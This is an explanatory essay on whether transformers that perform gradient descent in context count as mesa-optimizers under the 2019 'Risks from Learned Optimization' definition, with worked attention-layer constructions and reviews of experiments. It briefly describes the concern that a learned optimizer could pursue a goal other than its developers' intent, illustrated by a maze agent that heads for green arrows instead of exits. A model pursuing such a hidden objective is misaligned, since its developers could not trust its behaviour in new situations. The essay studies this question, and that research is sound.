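# Whether in-context gradient descent meets the explicit-objective definition of mesa-optimization

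## The 2019 definition of an optimizer and the networks it is applied to

A mesa-optimizer is a machine-learning model that is produced by one optimization process, training, and runs another of its own. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) worried that such a model might pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) applied the term to small networks that learn to continue a list of number pairs. They found that these networks process the pairs in much the same way as gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, and wrote that the networks "become mesa-optimizers".

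In a simplified version of the task, the network receives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and then the number 3 without its partner. A person would probably spot the doubling and answer 6. A computer can reach the same answer by fitting a straight line to the pairs, starting from a poor guess and correcting it in small steps. The simplest of the trained networks give the answer this procedure reaches after its first step, although nobody programmed them to fit lines and their weights do not change while they process the pairs.

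### Gradient descent, transformers and in-context learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers. Developers choose a loss function, which measures the network's mistakes as a single number, and then run a procedure that changes the weights to reduce that number. The usual procedure is gradient descent. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares it to looking for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and then stopping it. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. A number called the learning rate controls how far they move.

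We can fit the two pairs above by hand with the model y = wx, a line through the origin with slope w. The prediction error for each pair is y − wx, and the loss is half the average squared error. At w = 0 the loss is 5 and its gradient is −5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step moves w from 0 to 1. The loss falls to 1.25, and the model now predicts y = 3 for x = 3. A second step raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises them to 1.75 and 5.25. The steps approach the least-squares solution, w = 2, where the loss is zero and the prediction is 6.

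The networks in question are transformers, the type behind today's large language models. A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens. In a language model these are words or pieces of words, while in most of the number-pair experiments each token holds one input together with its answer. The network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. From each token, an attention layer computes three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query with the keys of the tokens in the input to get a score for each key. It then adds up the corresponding values in proportion to their scores and adds the result to the token's own vector. Before adding up the values, standard transformers put the scores through the softmax function,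 which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues left softmax out in their main experiments. The resulting operation, linear self-attention, is a plain product of queries, keys and values, and is much easier to analyze.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It doesn't change the weights, but a transformer's predictions can still improve as its input includes more examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with a prompt that pairs the French words *maison* and *chat* with "house" and "cat" and ends with *chien*, after which a language model outputs "dog".

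The effect is hard to study in language, because the model may simply recall translations from its training data. Garg and colleagues therefore trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on only linear functions. Each prompt gave examples of a new random function of 20 numbers, and the network had to predict the function's value for an input it had not yet seen. Determining such a function takes 20 examples. The network's average squared error (divided by 20, the number of inputs) was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Memory cannot explain this result, because the network was trained on about 32 million functions, and answering with the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2. So the network must contain some general procedure for working out a new function from examples.

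Von Oswald and colleagues took up the open question of which procedure this was. They studied smaller networks, some with only one attention layer, and compared the trained weights with weights they had constructed by hand to perform a step of gradient descent.

Two optimization processes are easy to confuse here. During training, gradient descent changes the network's weights to lower the training loss over many tasks. During a forward pass, the weights stay fixed, but the slope w of a simple model of the pairs in the input appears to change. The in-context loss is that model's error on those pairs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, accordingly describes the examples in a prompt as temporary training data. The dispute about mesa-optimization concerns only the second process, since nobody doubts that the first is optimization.

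### What the definition requires

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function, and if that function is "explicitly represented within the system". The search space can consist of outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar". A system could meet some of these conditions but not others.

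A system is an optimizer only if it does the search itself. An engineer who tries fifty designs for a tool and keeps the best has not made the tool an optimizer.

The definition requires a space of options. For a planning program the options are plans, and for a training run they are settings of the weights. For a network that continues number pairs, they are most obviously the possible slopes w, but they could also be the possible answers.

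The 2019 definition requires an objective, a criterion that ranks some options above others. The in-context loss would meet this requirement if a low loss counts as a high score.

The last condition is that the system itself represents this objective explicitly. Whether a system meets this condition depends heavily on what "explicitly" means, and the paper offers no test for it. A line of code that computes the loss would surely qualify, but it is much less clear what would qualify inside a neural network, where everything is an array of numbers. The paper's glossary instead says "internally-represented objective function", which may be a weaker requirement, since an objective could be present in a network without being spelled out in any particular place. Together, the conditions form the explicit-objective criterion.

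Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters, such as the weights of a network, and improve them with respect to an objective. Planning algorithms also count because they search through plans and pick those that do well. Image classifiers generally do not count because they do no optimizing themselves, although training has optimized them for low error. In the paper's comparison with evolution, plants are not optimizers either, because they only follow heuristics produced by natural selection, whereas human brains run their own optimization algorithms.

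An optimizer is a mesa-optimizer if a base optimizer, usually some form of gradient descent, found it while searching for a model that does well on a task. ("Mesa" is meant as a Greek counterpart to "meta", for a level below instead of above.) Programmers specify the base objective, which the base optimizer uses to select models, but not the mesa-objective, which the mesa-optimizer uses to choose between its own options. A system with hand-coded search is therefore an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer. The paper mentions TreeQN, a learning agent whose designers built a tree search into it, as an illustration of what training might one day produce unaided. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for the whole network and warn against picturing a small agent inside it.

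The number-pair networks pass the test of origin, since training produced their weights. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) studied transformers trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. They use the word "mesa-optimizer" to emphasize that the mechanism "is acquired through training". That is a fair use of the "mesa" part of the term. But training also produces image classifiers, so a mechanism's origin cannot show that it is an optimizer.

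### Bottle caps and the case for looking inside

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, meaning the algorithm it physically implements, and not by its input-output behavior. Their example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water.

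The bottle cap example comes from Filan's blog post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, in which he gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it. Filan was arguing against definitions on which a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system did not exist. By that standard the cap is an optimizer. A defender could rule the cap out because it is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. Filan answers this with a second example. His liver is complicated and hard to describe, and without it his bank balance would be much lower, but it would be odd to conclude that it is optimizing his bank balance. He concluded that a definition should involve the internal details of the algorithm.

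Hubinger gave a more practical reason when Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2021). Two models can behave identically throughout training even if one has an internal objective and the other only a collection of heuristics. They may then behave differently in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones that matter for safety. Models with different objectives raise the same problem. If developers train a model on small mazes with a green arrow at every exit, a model that heads for exits will behave the same as one that heads for green arrows until someone moves the arrow. Filan objected that training selects mostly on behavior, and that researchers could say little about what goes on inside networks, so a definition based on behavior might be easier to reason with. Hubinger accepted the premise but replied that behavior in training doesn't show which kind of model has emerged, and that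 predicting which kind will emerge requires some idea of what an optimizer looks like internally.

The 2019 definition concerns what happens between a network's input and output, so agreement with gradient descent's predictions is not enough to show that the number-pair networks meet it. That agreement describes the networks' behavior. It may reveal their behavioral objective, which is Hubinger and colleagues' term for whatever a system appears to be optimizing, but they say that even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioral objective.

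The 2019 definition is also unfinished. "Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that there is "no general and precise definition of 'optimizer'", and that this gap, combined with how little researchers could see inside neural networks, would make it hard to judge whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer. In the interview two years later, Hubinger called optimization notoriously difficult to define. Filan had hoped for a definition that would let people determine whether a system was an optimizer by inspecting its mechanism. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

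The number-pair networks, at least, are much easier to inspect, because a single layer of linear self-attention amounts to a short formula that describes everything it does. The definition is still vague, which may leave some cases undecided but does not prevent checking its conditions one by one.

### An objective or an update rule

A trained network that carries out gradient descent in its forward pass would seem to be a mesa-optimizer, because the 2019 paper counts learning algorithms as optimizers and gradient descent is the most familiar learning algorithm. Filan also counts gradient ascent (the same method run uphill) as an optimization algorithm, because he can tell that every iteration improves on its objective a bit. Hubinger and colleagues said that research on networks that learn how to learn seemed closest, among existing work, to producing a mesa-optimizer.

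The weak point is the meaning of "carries out gradient descent." In an ordinary training run, the program contains the loss function, and the computer repeatedly derives the gradient from it. An attention layer might contain only the formula that results from that derivation. Zhao's formula for the first step from w = 0 multiplies each known answer by its input and by the new input, averages the products, and scales the average by the learning rate. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3, this gives 0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) / 2 = 3, the same prediction as before, without calculating a slope or a loss.

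The first of the two papers by von Oswald and colleagues is ambiguous about whether the loss is "explicitly represented", as the 2019 definition requires. Its introduction describes transformers as constructing a loss function from the input data and learning from the gradients of that loss, but its formal hypothesis calls the same loss "implicit".

The same network can therefore be described in two ways. In one description, the network represents an objective, the in-context loss, and searches the possible slopes for one that does well on it. In the other, the network applies an update rule, a fixed formula that turns the pairs and the current prediction into the next prediction. The loss is then part of the researchers' explanation of why the formula works, much as the wish to keep water in a bottle explains the shape of the cap. Both descriptions fit the same predictions, but only the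 first satisfies the 2019 definition.

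## How an attention layer carries out a step of gradient descent

A single layer of linear self-attention can compute a gradient descent step exactly. Von Oswald and colleagues proved this by choosing the layer's weights by hand and showing that its output matches the result of the step. They started with the formula for gradient descent on a linear model and rearranged it into the form of attention. Their construction assumes that every token already holds both an input and its target, the known answer for that input, although a network can also build such tokens itself by copying.

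### Changing the targets instead of the weights

The model is y = Wx. In general x and y are lists of numbers and W is a matrix, but for the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) all three are single numbers, and W is the slope w. For N pairs, the loss is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over the pairs and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

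ΔW = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ) xᵢᵀ

Each term in this sum multiplies the prediction error for one pair by that pair's input. The raised T turns the input from a column into a row, so the product has the same shape as W. For the two pairs, with w = 0 and η = 0.2, this is the step that moved the slope to 1 and lowered the loss from 5 to 1.25.

An ordinary training program would now store the new slope, but Von Oswald and colleagues keep the old weights and change the targets instead. After the step, the prediction error for a pair is yᵢ − (W + ΔW)xᵢ. This equals (yᵢ − ΔWxᵢ) − Wxᵢ, the error the old model would make if the target were yᵢ − ΔWxᵢ. The new weights with the old targets therefore give the same loss as the old weights with the new targets. In the example, the targets drop from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. The old line, with slope 0, misses these new targets by 1 and 2, which gives a loss of (1 +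 4)/4 = 1.25, the same as the line with slope 1 has on the original pairs.

The new targets still depend on ΔW, but there is a way to calculate them without it. Putting the formula for ΔW into the product ΔWx, for any input x, and moving x inside the sum gives

ΔWx = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)(xᵢ·x)

The last factor is a dot product, a number that measures how much two inputs point in the same direction. The formula shows how much a gradient step changes the prediction for x. It adds up the prediction errors for the known pairs, giving more weight to pairs whose inputs resemble x. With a starting weight of zero, it reduces to Zhao's formula for the first step, which gave a prediction of 3 for the new input 3.

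Linear attention also adds up values, each weighted by the product of its key and the query. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace the connection to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964. The output of a linear layer trained by gradient descent equals the output of its initial weights plus an attention sum over all its training examples, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Irie and colleagues used this to look for the training examples that contributed to an ordinary network's predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues instead asked which weights would make an attention layer compute a gradient step.

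### The layer's weights

In their construction, the token for each pair is the vector (xᵢ, yᵢ). A final token, the test token, holds the new input and a zero in place of the unknown target. The input to the network in the example is therefore (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0). The layer has four weight matrices:

- The key and query matrices are identical. They copy a token's input and replace its target with zero, so multiplying one token's key by another's query gives the dot product of the two inputs.
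- The value matrix puts W₀xᵢ − yᵢ in the target's place and zero in the input's place. W₀ is the starting weight of the linear model, so this value is the first prediction error with its sign reversed.
- The projection matrix, which an attention layer applies to the sum of the values, multiplies everything by η/N, which is 0.1 in the example.

The layer adds the result to each token. The input entry stays the same, and the target entry changes from yⱼ to yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ, which is the new target from the derivation.

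The test token's query is 3 and the keys of the two pairs are 1 and 2, so the scores are 3 and 6. With a starting weight of zero, the values are −2 and −4. The weighted sum is −2×3 − 4×6 = −30, and the projection matrix scales it to −3. The layer adds this to the test token's target entry, which starts at zero, so the token becomes (3, −3). Multiplying the target entry by −1 gives the prediction, 3. The entry is negative because the layer subtracts the change in prediction from every token's target entry, and the test token's entry starts at zero.

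The same layer updates the tokens of the two pairs at the same time. The first token has a query of 1, so its scores are 1 and 2 and its target entry changes by 0.1 × (−2×1 − 4×2) = −1. The second token's target entry changes by −2. The three tokens leave the layer as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, −3).

Other matrices also work. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the output depends only on two products, projection times value and key times query. Doubling one product and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, so a trained layer could spread the learning rate over several matrices rather than store it in a particular one.

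### Adding a second layer

If the starting weight is zero, a second layer with exactly the same weights takes a second step. This works even though its value matrix still contains the starting weight 0 and the slope has moved to 1, because the target entries have changed. They now hold 1 and 2, the prediction errors of the line with slope 1 on the original pairs. A first step from zero on these new targets is the same as a second step on the old ones.

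In the second layer the values are −1 and −2. The scores for the test token are again 3 and 6, so its entry changes by 0.1 × (−1×3 − 2×6) = −1.5. This takes the entry from −3 to −4.5, and the prediction becomes 4.5. The target entries of the pairs fall to 0.5 and 1, which are the errors of a line with slope 1.5. The loss of that line is (0.25 + 1)/4 = 0.3125.

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, proved that this continues through any number of layers. They considered the original extension to several layers unclear and found changing the targets unnatural, since in ordinary machine learning the targets stay fixed while the model's predictions change. In their version, which starts from zero weights, the target entry after layer l is the prediction error, yⱼ − w⁽ˡ⁾xⱼ, where w⁽ˡ⁾ is the weight after l gradient steps. As layers are added,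 the errors for the pairs shrink and the prediction approaches the least-squares solution. In the example, every layer halves the errors, so ten layers would predict about 5.994 where the exact answer is 6.

Another correction by Ding and colleagues is that the test token must not contribute its own key and value. This matters only from the second layer on, because the token's target entry is zero in the first. In the second layer the entry is −3, and it would count as the prediction error of a third pair. The prediction would then fall from 3 to 1.8 instead of rising to 4.5.

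Language models normally use causal attention, in which a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the first pair receives none from the second. After one causal layer, the target entries are 1.8 and 2. These correspond to a slope of 0.2 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so no single linear model describes the state of the network. After two layers the prediction is 4.74, which happens to be closer to 6, but Ding and colleagues showed that adding layers to such a network need not bring it closer to the least-squares solution, even with an unlimited number of examples. In their later paper on next-item prediction, von Oswald and colleagues accept this analysis. They show that one causal layer can still take an exact gradient step for every position in a sequence, but they call the result of stacking such layers a biased algorithm and propose a different construction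 for deep networks.

The step itself can also be more general. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that each layer can have its own step size, or a matrix in place of the step size. Such a matrix preconditions the step, meaning that it makes descent faster in some directions than in others. The matrix sits in the product of the key and query weights, where the original construction has only ones and zeros. (GD++, the variant that von Oswald and colleagues found in trained networks with several layers, changes the input entries as well.)

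All of these results are exact only without softmax. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that a softmax layer approximates a gradient step when the input is long, and that a stack of such layers approximates several steps. The tokens in its construction also hold an input and a prediction error. In a simulation, eight layers matched eight gradient steps almost exactly once the input contained a few hundred examples.

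### What the layers compute and what they leave out

The table below lists the quantities in the two-layer example. The first three rows are numbers in the network's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. The last two rows describe the equivalent run of gradient descent.

| Quantity | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | In the activations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target entry of the first pair | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
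| Target entry of the second pair | 4 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Target entry of the test token | 0 | −3 | −4.5 | Yes |
| Slope w | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | No |
| Loss | 5 | 1.25 | 0.3125 | No |

At every stage, the network's activations contain the three unchanged inputs, the current prediction errors, and the negative of the running prediction for the new input. Each layer also computes keys, queries, values and scores. The network does not keep the original targets, because the first layer overwrites 2 and 4 with 1 and 2.

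The weight W is missing because the derivation removed it. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis that restates the proof for many layers, likewise describes the network as applying the gradient updates to the targets without computing an explicit parameter update. An outside observer can still work out the slope by changing the new input slightly and measuring how much the prediction changes. Von Oswald and colleagues used this method to compare their trained networks with gradient descent.

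An important qualification concerns the order of multiplication. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linear attention is equivalent to a design from the early 1990s in which one network sets the weights of another while it processes the input. Von Oswald and colleagues built on that result. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, explain the equivalence with the identity V(Kᵀq) = (VKᵀ)q, where V holds the values, K the keys and q the query. The left side computes the scores first, as in the example above, while the right side combines the values and keys into a matrix and then applies it to the query.

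In the first layer of the example, the second method gives −2×1 − 4×2 = −10, which the projection matrix scales to −1. This is the change in slope with its sign reversed. Whether the change in slope appears anywhere depends on how a programmer arranges the calculation, although the output is the same either way. Even the second method doesn't produce the full slope of 1.5 after two layers, because the second layer would compute only the second change, −0.5 with its sign also reversed, and nothing in the network would add the two changes together. Softmax attention rules out the second method, because softmax is applied to the scores before they are multiplied by the values.

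*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) constructs a transformer that does store the weights. It appeared at about the same time as the simpler construction by von Oswald and colleagues. The transformer needs several full layers, including their nonlinear parts, to take a gradient step on a single example. These layers copy, multiply and add numbers in sequence to produce the updated weight vector as an intermediate result, which the network then multiplies by the new input. In-context gradient descent can therefore involve an explicit W, even though the simpler construction has none.

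The loss does not appear under either order of multiplication. It could be computed by squaring the prediction errors in the two target entries, adding the squares and dividing by four. The layer cannot square the errors because its keys and queries contain only inputs, so it multiplies errors by products of inputs but never by each other.

The first layer's calculation is consistent with losses other than squared error. Irie and Gershman list a different loss for networks that add up products of values and keys, as linear attention does. Applied to the number pairs, it would be −(1/N) Σ yᵢwxᵢ, which falls without limit as the slope w grows. At w = 0 both losses have a gradient of −5, so one step on either gives a slope of 1 and a prediction of 3. The alternative loss has the same gradient everywhere, so a second step on it would move the slope to 2. The second layer instead moves the slope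 to 1.5, as squared error requires, because it works on the prediction errors left by the first layer.

Each layer computes one change for each token and adds it. The network never compares candidates, such as a slope of 1 and a slope of 0, or a prediction of 3 and one of 4.5, to pick the better one.

### What the weights fix and what the input supplies

In the construction, the weights determine the form of the update, which is a sum of prediction errors weighted by dot products. They also determine the starting point, through W₀ in the value matrix, and the learning rate. The number of layers sets the number of steps. The keys, queries, values and scores depend on the pairs and the new input, so the same formula produces changes that differ in direction and length from one input to the next.

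If the starting weight W₀ is not zero, the test token's target entry has to begin as −W₀x instead of 0, so that the read-out before any step gives the starting model's prediction. The starting weight is harder to identify in trained networks. Von Oswald and colleagues write that it is "hidden" in the network's parameters, so they did not expect perfect agreement with their own gradient descent runs.

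The projection matrix contains η/N, so the weights fix the number of pairs as well as the learning rate. A layer built for two pairs multiplies by 0.1 however many pairs it receives. If the input listed both example pairs twice, the average loss and its gradient would not change, but the layer's sum would double. The slope would then move from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1.

A fixed step size can also make the predictions worse. Suppose the same layer receives the pairs (3, 6) and (4, 8), which follow the same doubling rule but have larger inputs. The slope changes by 0.1 × (6×3 + 8×4) = 5, far past the correct value of 2, and the loss rises from 25 to 56.25. Ordinary gradient descent with this learning rate would overshoot in the same way, but a programmer could add a check that tries a smaller step if the loss has risen. The attention layer has no such check, and a second identical layer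 would overshoot in the other direction, to a slope of −2.5.

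## What trained networks were found to compute

The construction proves that an attention layer can take a gradient step, but not that training produces such a layer. Training does produce one in the simplest case, where a single layer of linear self-attention trained on suitable data ends up with almost the same weights as the hand-constructed layer. Deeper trained networks follow a modified form of gradient descent. The evidence that large language models perform gradient descent in context is much weaker.

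### One trained layer

Von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks on random linear functions of ten numbers. Each prompt contained ten input-target pairs and one new input, with all inputs between −1 and 1. The targets contained no noise, so ten pairs were just enough to determine the function. Every training step used new functions, and the loss measured only the error on the new input.

"Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" compares the trained layer with one step of gradient descent from zero weights, using the learning rate that worked best on 10,000 tasks. Averaged over the random functions and inputs, one step at even the best learning rate removes only about half of the squared error of always answering zero.

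On 10,000 validation tasks, the two methods gave nearly the same predictions and had the same average loss. The researchers also found the weights of each method's implied linear model by measuring how sensitive its predictions were to small changes in the new input. The two sets of weights were almost identical in direction and length.

Different algorithms can give the same outputs, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the layers' weights. They corrected for differences in scale that do not affect the output, then averaged the trained and constructed matrices. The resulting layer had the same loss as the two originals. This suggests that the agreement extends beyond the tasks in the test, but it is not fully independent of the output comparison. Two matrix products determine the output of a linear layer, so layers that agree on all inputs must have nearly the same products.

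Another test used inputs from a wider range than in training. The layer's error rose quickly, as did the error of gradient descent with the same fixed learning rate, and the layer showed no sign of correcting its step size. Both overshoot, as in the earlier example with the pairs (3, 6) and (4, 8), because doubling the inputs also doubles the targets, which makes the change in the weights four times as large. In the ten-number task, a gradient step does no better than predicting zero once the inputs are about 1.4 times as large as in training. At twice the size, its squared error is about five times that of predicting zero.

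The researchers also applied the layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. With unscaled updates, both the layer and gradient descent soon diverged. When the researchers multiplied both updates by 0.75, the loss fell steadily over 50 steps, at the same rate for both. The layer had therefore learned an update rule that also works on the results of earlier updates, although the researchers had to choose the scaling factor.

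The trained layer matches gradient descent only when it is trained on enough different tasks. When von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer on a fixed set of 128 tasks, it did not align with gradient descent. With more than about 2,000 tasks, the alignment was almost perfect.

### Deeper networks and GD++

Networks with more layers do better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues first saw this in a network that applies the same layer twice. To explain its advantage, they proposed GD++, a variant in which each layer changes the inputs as well as the targets. Every input x becomes (I − γXXᵀ)x, where I is the identity matrix, X holds the inputs of all the pairs, and γ is a small number.

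This helps because gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another. A step small enough for the first direction is far too small for the second. Suppose the squared inputs sum to 9 along one direction and 1 along another. With γ = 0.08, GD++ multiplies the inputs by 1 − 0.08×9 = 0.28 along the first direction and by 0.92 along the second. The sums of squares become 0.71 and 0.85, so one step size suits both. This is a form of preconditioning that the network computes from the examples in the input, instead of storing a fixed matrix in its weights.

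For tasks with 25 pairs, the γ extracted from the trained weights was 0.099. Across directions and tasks, the sums of squares ranged from about 0.1 to 7.7, a ratio of roughly 80. Applying GD++ with this γ cuts the ratio to about 16. A one-layer network cannot benefit, because the changed inputs affect only the next layer. This explains why plain gradient descent was enough to describe the one-layer networks.

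GD++ matched the two-layer network almost perfectly, and averaging the trained and constructed weights again left the loss unchanged. A five-layer network with separate weights in each layer was harder to match, and von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a learning rate and a γ for each layer. The predictions then agreed closely, but averaging the weights usually raised the loss. The researchers attributed this to the many ways rescaling one layer can offset rescaling another, and left a better correction to future work.

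GD++ is weaker evidence than the one-layer result, because the researchers introduced it after plain gradient descent had failed to fit, and each adjustable number in it makes a fit easier to achieve. But they tuned these numbers with the same training procedure as the network, to reduce prediction errors rather than to imitate the network's outputs, so the close fit is more than curve-fitting. Still, it supports a looser claim, that deeper networks run some iterative method related to gradient descent.

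### Predicting the next item in a sequence

Unlike language models, the networks in the first experiments were trained specifically to learn from examples. In their later paper, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest version, each item is a list of numbers, and a random matrix turns each item into the next, with a little noise. Every sequence has a new matrix, so the network has to estimate it from the items so far, using each item as an input and the one after it as the target.

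The construction needs an input and a target in the same token, but a standard token holds only one item. The trained networks built such combined tokens in their first layer, which the researchers call token binding. They tested for it with probes, simple models trained to read a quantity out of a network's activations. A linear probe recovered item 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at position 50, but its error rose quickly for earlier items. When each item revealed only part of the information needed to predict the next, the probe could also recover items 46 to 48, so the first layer had collected more of the past.

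Token binding also explains why the trained networks fell short on ordinary regression tasks, in which inputs and answers alternate. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the networks improved with more examples but did not reach the best possible predictions, because they bound every item to the next, including each answer to the unrelated input that followed. In the list 1, 2, 2, 4, this adds a false pair (2, 2) to the true pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and least squares on all three gives a slope of about 1.56 instead of 2. The first layer's pairing therefore determines which in-context loss the later layers reduce, and on these tasks the first layer still used the pairing from training.

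When von Oswald and colleagues supplied tokens that were already bound, a single linear layer again learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In a six-layer linear network, the weight matrices had a simple block structure, and the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with 16 at almost no loss in accuracy. This compression shows that the learned computation is highly regular, but it does not identify the algorithm, and the researchers found the shorter expression difficult to interpret as optimization.

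They therefore trained two more kinds of probe. One read out the next item, which the network has to predict. Its accuracy improved from layer to layer and with longer sequences, as expected if each layer took another step towards the solution. But any network that gradually refines its predictions would show this improvement, whatever its method. The other probe read out preconditioned inputs, (SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹s, where s is the current item, S contains the earlier ones and λ is a constant. Its accuracy also improved with depth. This is more specific evidence, because preconditioned inputs have a clear role in one algorithm, where a single gradient step on them gives the least-squares solution (with a small penalty on large weights).

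Akyürek and colleagues had earlier looked for the weights of the in-context model in trained transformers and found that the late layers encode them, though only a nonlinear probe could recover them well. Some networks would then represent the slope w, or something equivalent to it. These were full transformers, so the finding does not contradict the results for single linear layers.

Together, these probes found earlier items, predictions, preconditioned inputs and model weights. None of the probes was trained to read out the in-context loss, which measures how well the current model fits the examples. A network could contain all four quantities without containing that loss.

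### How the data affect the learned algorithm

Experiments alone cannot establish when training produces gradient descent. For a single linear layer on regression tasks, Ahn and colleagues proved that the weights with the lowest expected training loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. The preconditioning matrix depends on how the inputs are distributed. If the inputs vary equally and independently in all directions, as in the ten-number tasks, the matrix reduces to an ordinary learning rate.

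Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the training process in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*. Their layer predicts the next item in a sequence, where each entry is the corresponding entry of the previous item times a complex number of magnitude one. This number is fixed within a sequence but differs between sequences. They proved that training converges to a layer that performs exactly one step of plain gradient descent if the first item meets a symmetry condition, which independent random entries with a mean of zero satisfy. Positive and negative values then cancel on average, so training never creates connections between different entries, and the weight matrices keep the simple form of the construction.

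The proof assumes that the matrices start in this simple form. In simulations with random starting weights, they still developed it, although the learning rate could differ between entries. The condition on the data matters more. If every sequence starts with a list of ones, the cancellation fails, and Zheng and colleagues proved that the trained layer then does not perform plain gradient descent. In their simulation, the layer developed connections between entries, which they interpret as a kind of preconditioning.

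A layer that implements one step of gradient descent exactly can still predict poorly. When the first item comes from a normal distribution, the trained layer's predictions average only a fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence. After one step, each predicted entry equals the correct entry multiplied by a factor proportional to the square of the correct entry's size. No single learning rate suits both small and large entries, and training settles on a low one because overshooting on large entries adds so much to the loss.

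### Softmax attention and other mechanisms

Almost all of these exact results concern linear attention. In the first experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax attention head could not match one step of gradient descent, but two heads came much closer. For small scores, softmax gives roughly a constant plus the linear score, and after training the two heads combined so that the unwanted terms nearly canceled. Their loss was still higher than that of gradient descent.

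Softmax was less of a problem in the deeper networks trained for sequence prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues took a trained transformer with standard components and replaced one attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its output. If the items contained enough numbers, this made little difference from the second layer onward. The first layer could not be replaced, which fits its role in token binding, since softmax is good at copying single tokens. As sequences grew longer, the prediction errors of transformers with three and seven attention layers also fell in almost the same way as those of three and seven steps of a preconditioned algorithm, which the researchers had tuned for accuracy rather than for agreement with the transformers.

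Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied a single softmax layer on a classification task. Each prompt contained 100 labeled points from five classes, and the layer had to classify a new point. They showed that the layer can carry out a step of kernel gradient descent, which is gradient descent on a model that compares points by a measure of similarity, the kernel. Apart from a constant factor, the score for each class is

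Σ yᵢ exp(xᵢ·x/σ²) / Σ exp(xᵢ·x/σ²)

where yᵢ is 1 if point i belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, x is the new point, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. A trained layer closely matched this formula across 512 prompts in loss, in confidence and in the probability of the correct class. Two tuned numbers, σ and the constant factor, were enough to describe it.

The formula is also a weighted vote in which nearby points count more. To read it as gradient descent, Dragutinović and colleagues treat the sum in the denominator as part of the learning rate. This sum depends on the new point, so each new point gets a step of its own size, whereas a step of ordinary gradient descent produces one updated model that is used for every prediction. The variable rate is useful, because a version without it was about as accurate but made less confident predictions. However, it makes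 the comparison with an ordinary learning algorithm looser. Some training runs also led to a different strategy, in which the layer attends to the most distant points and rules out their classes.

Other networks learn in context by mechanisms that look quite different from gradient descent. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. They used chains with ten states and varied the number of different chains in the training data. They then traced which connections affected the networks' predictions.

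With many chains, the networks developed an induction head. The first layer copies each state to the position after it, and the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed them. With few chains, the networks memorized them instead. They averaged information about neighboring states into a vector that identified the chain, and later parts of the network used it to retrieve that chain's probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues moved this vector from one sequence to another, the network's predictions followed the chain the vector came from.

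The boundary lay at about 94 chains. Above it, networks first developed an induction head, but with up to an estimated 7,000 chains they would eventually switch to memorization if training continued. The boundary depended on how fast the two mechanisms developed. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the boundary, and helping the network identify chains raised it about tenfold. In-context learning therefore does not prove in-context gradient descent, because the memorizing networks adapt to a sequence by recognizing a chain they have already stored.

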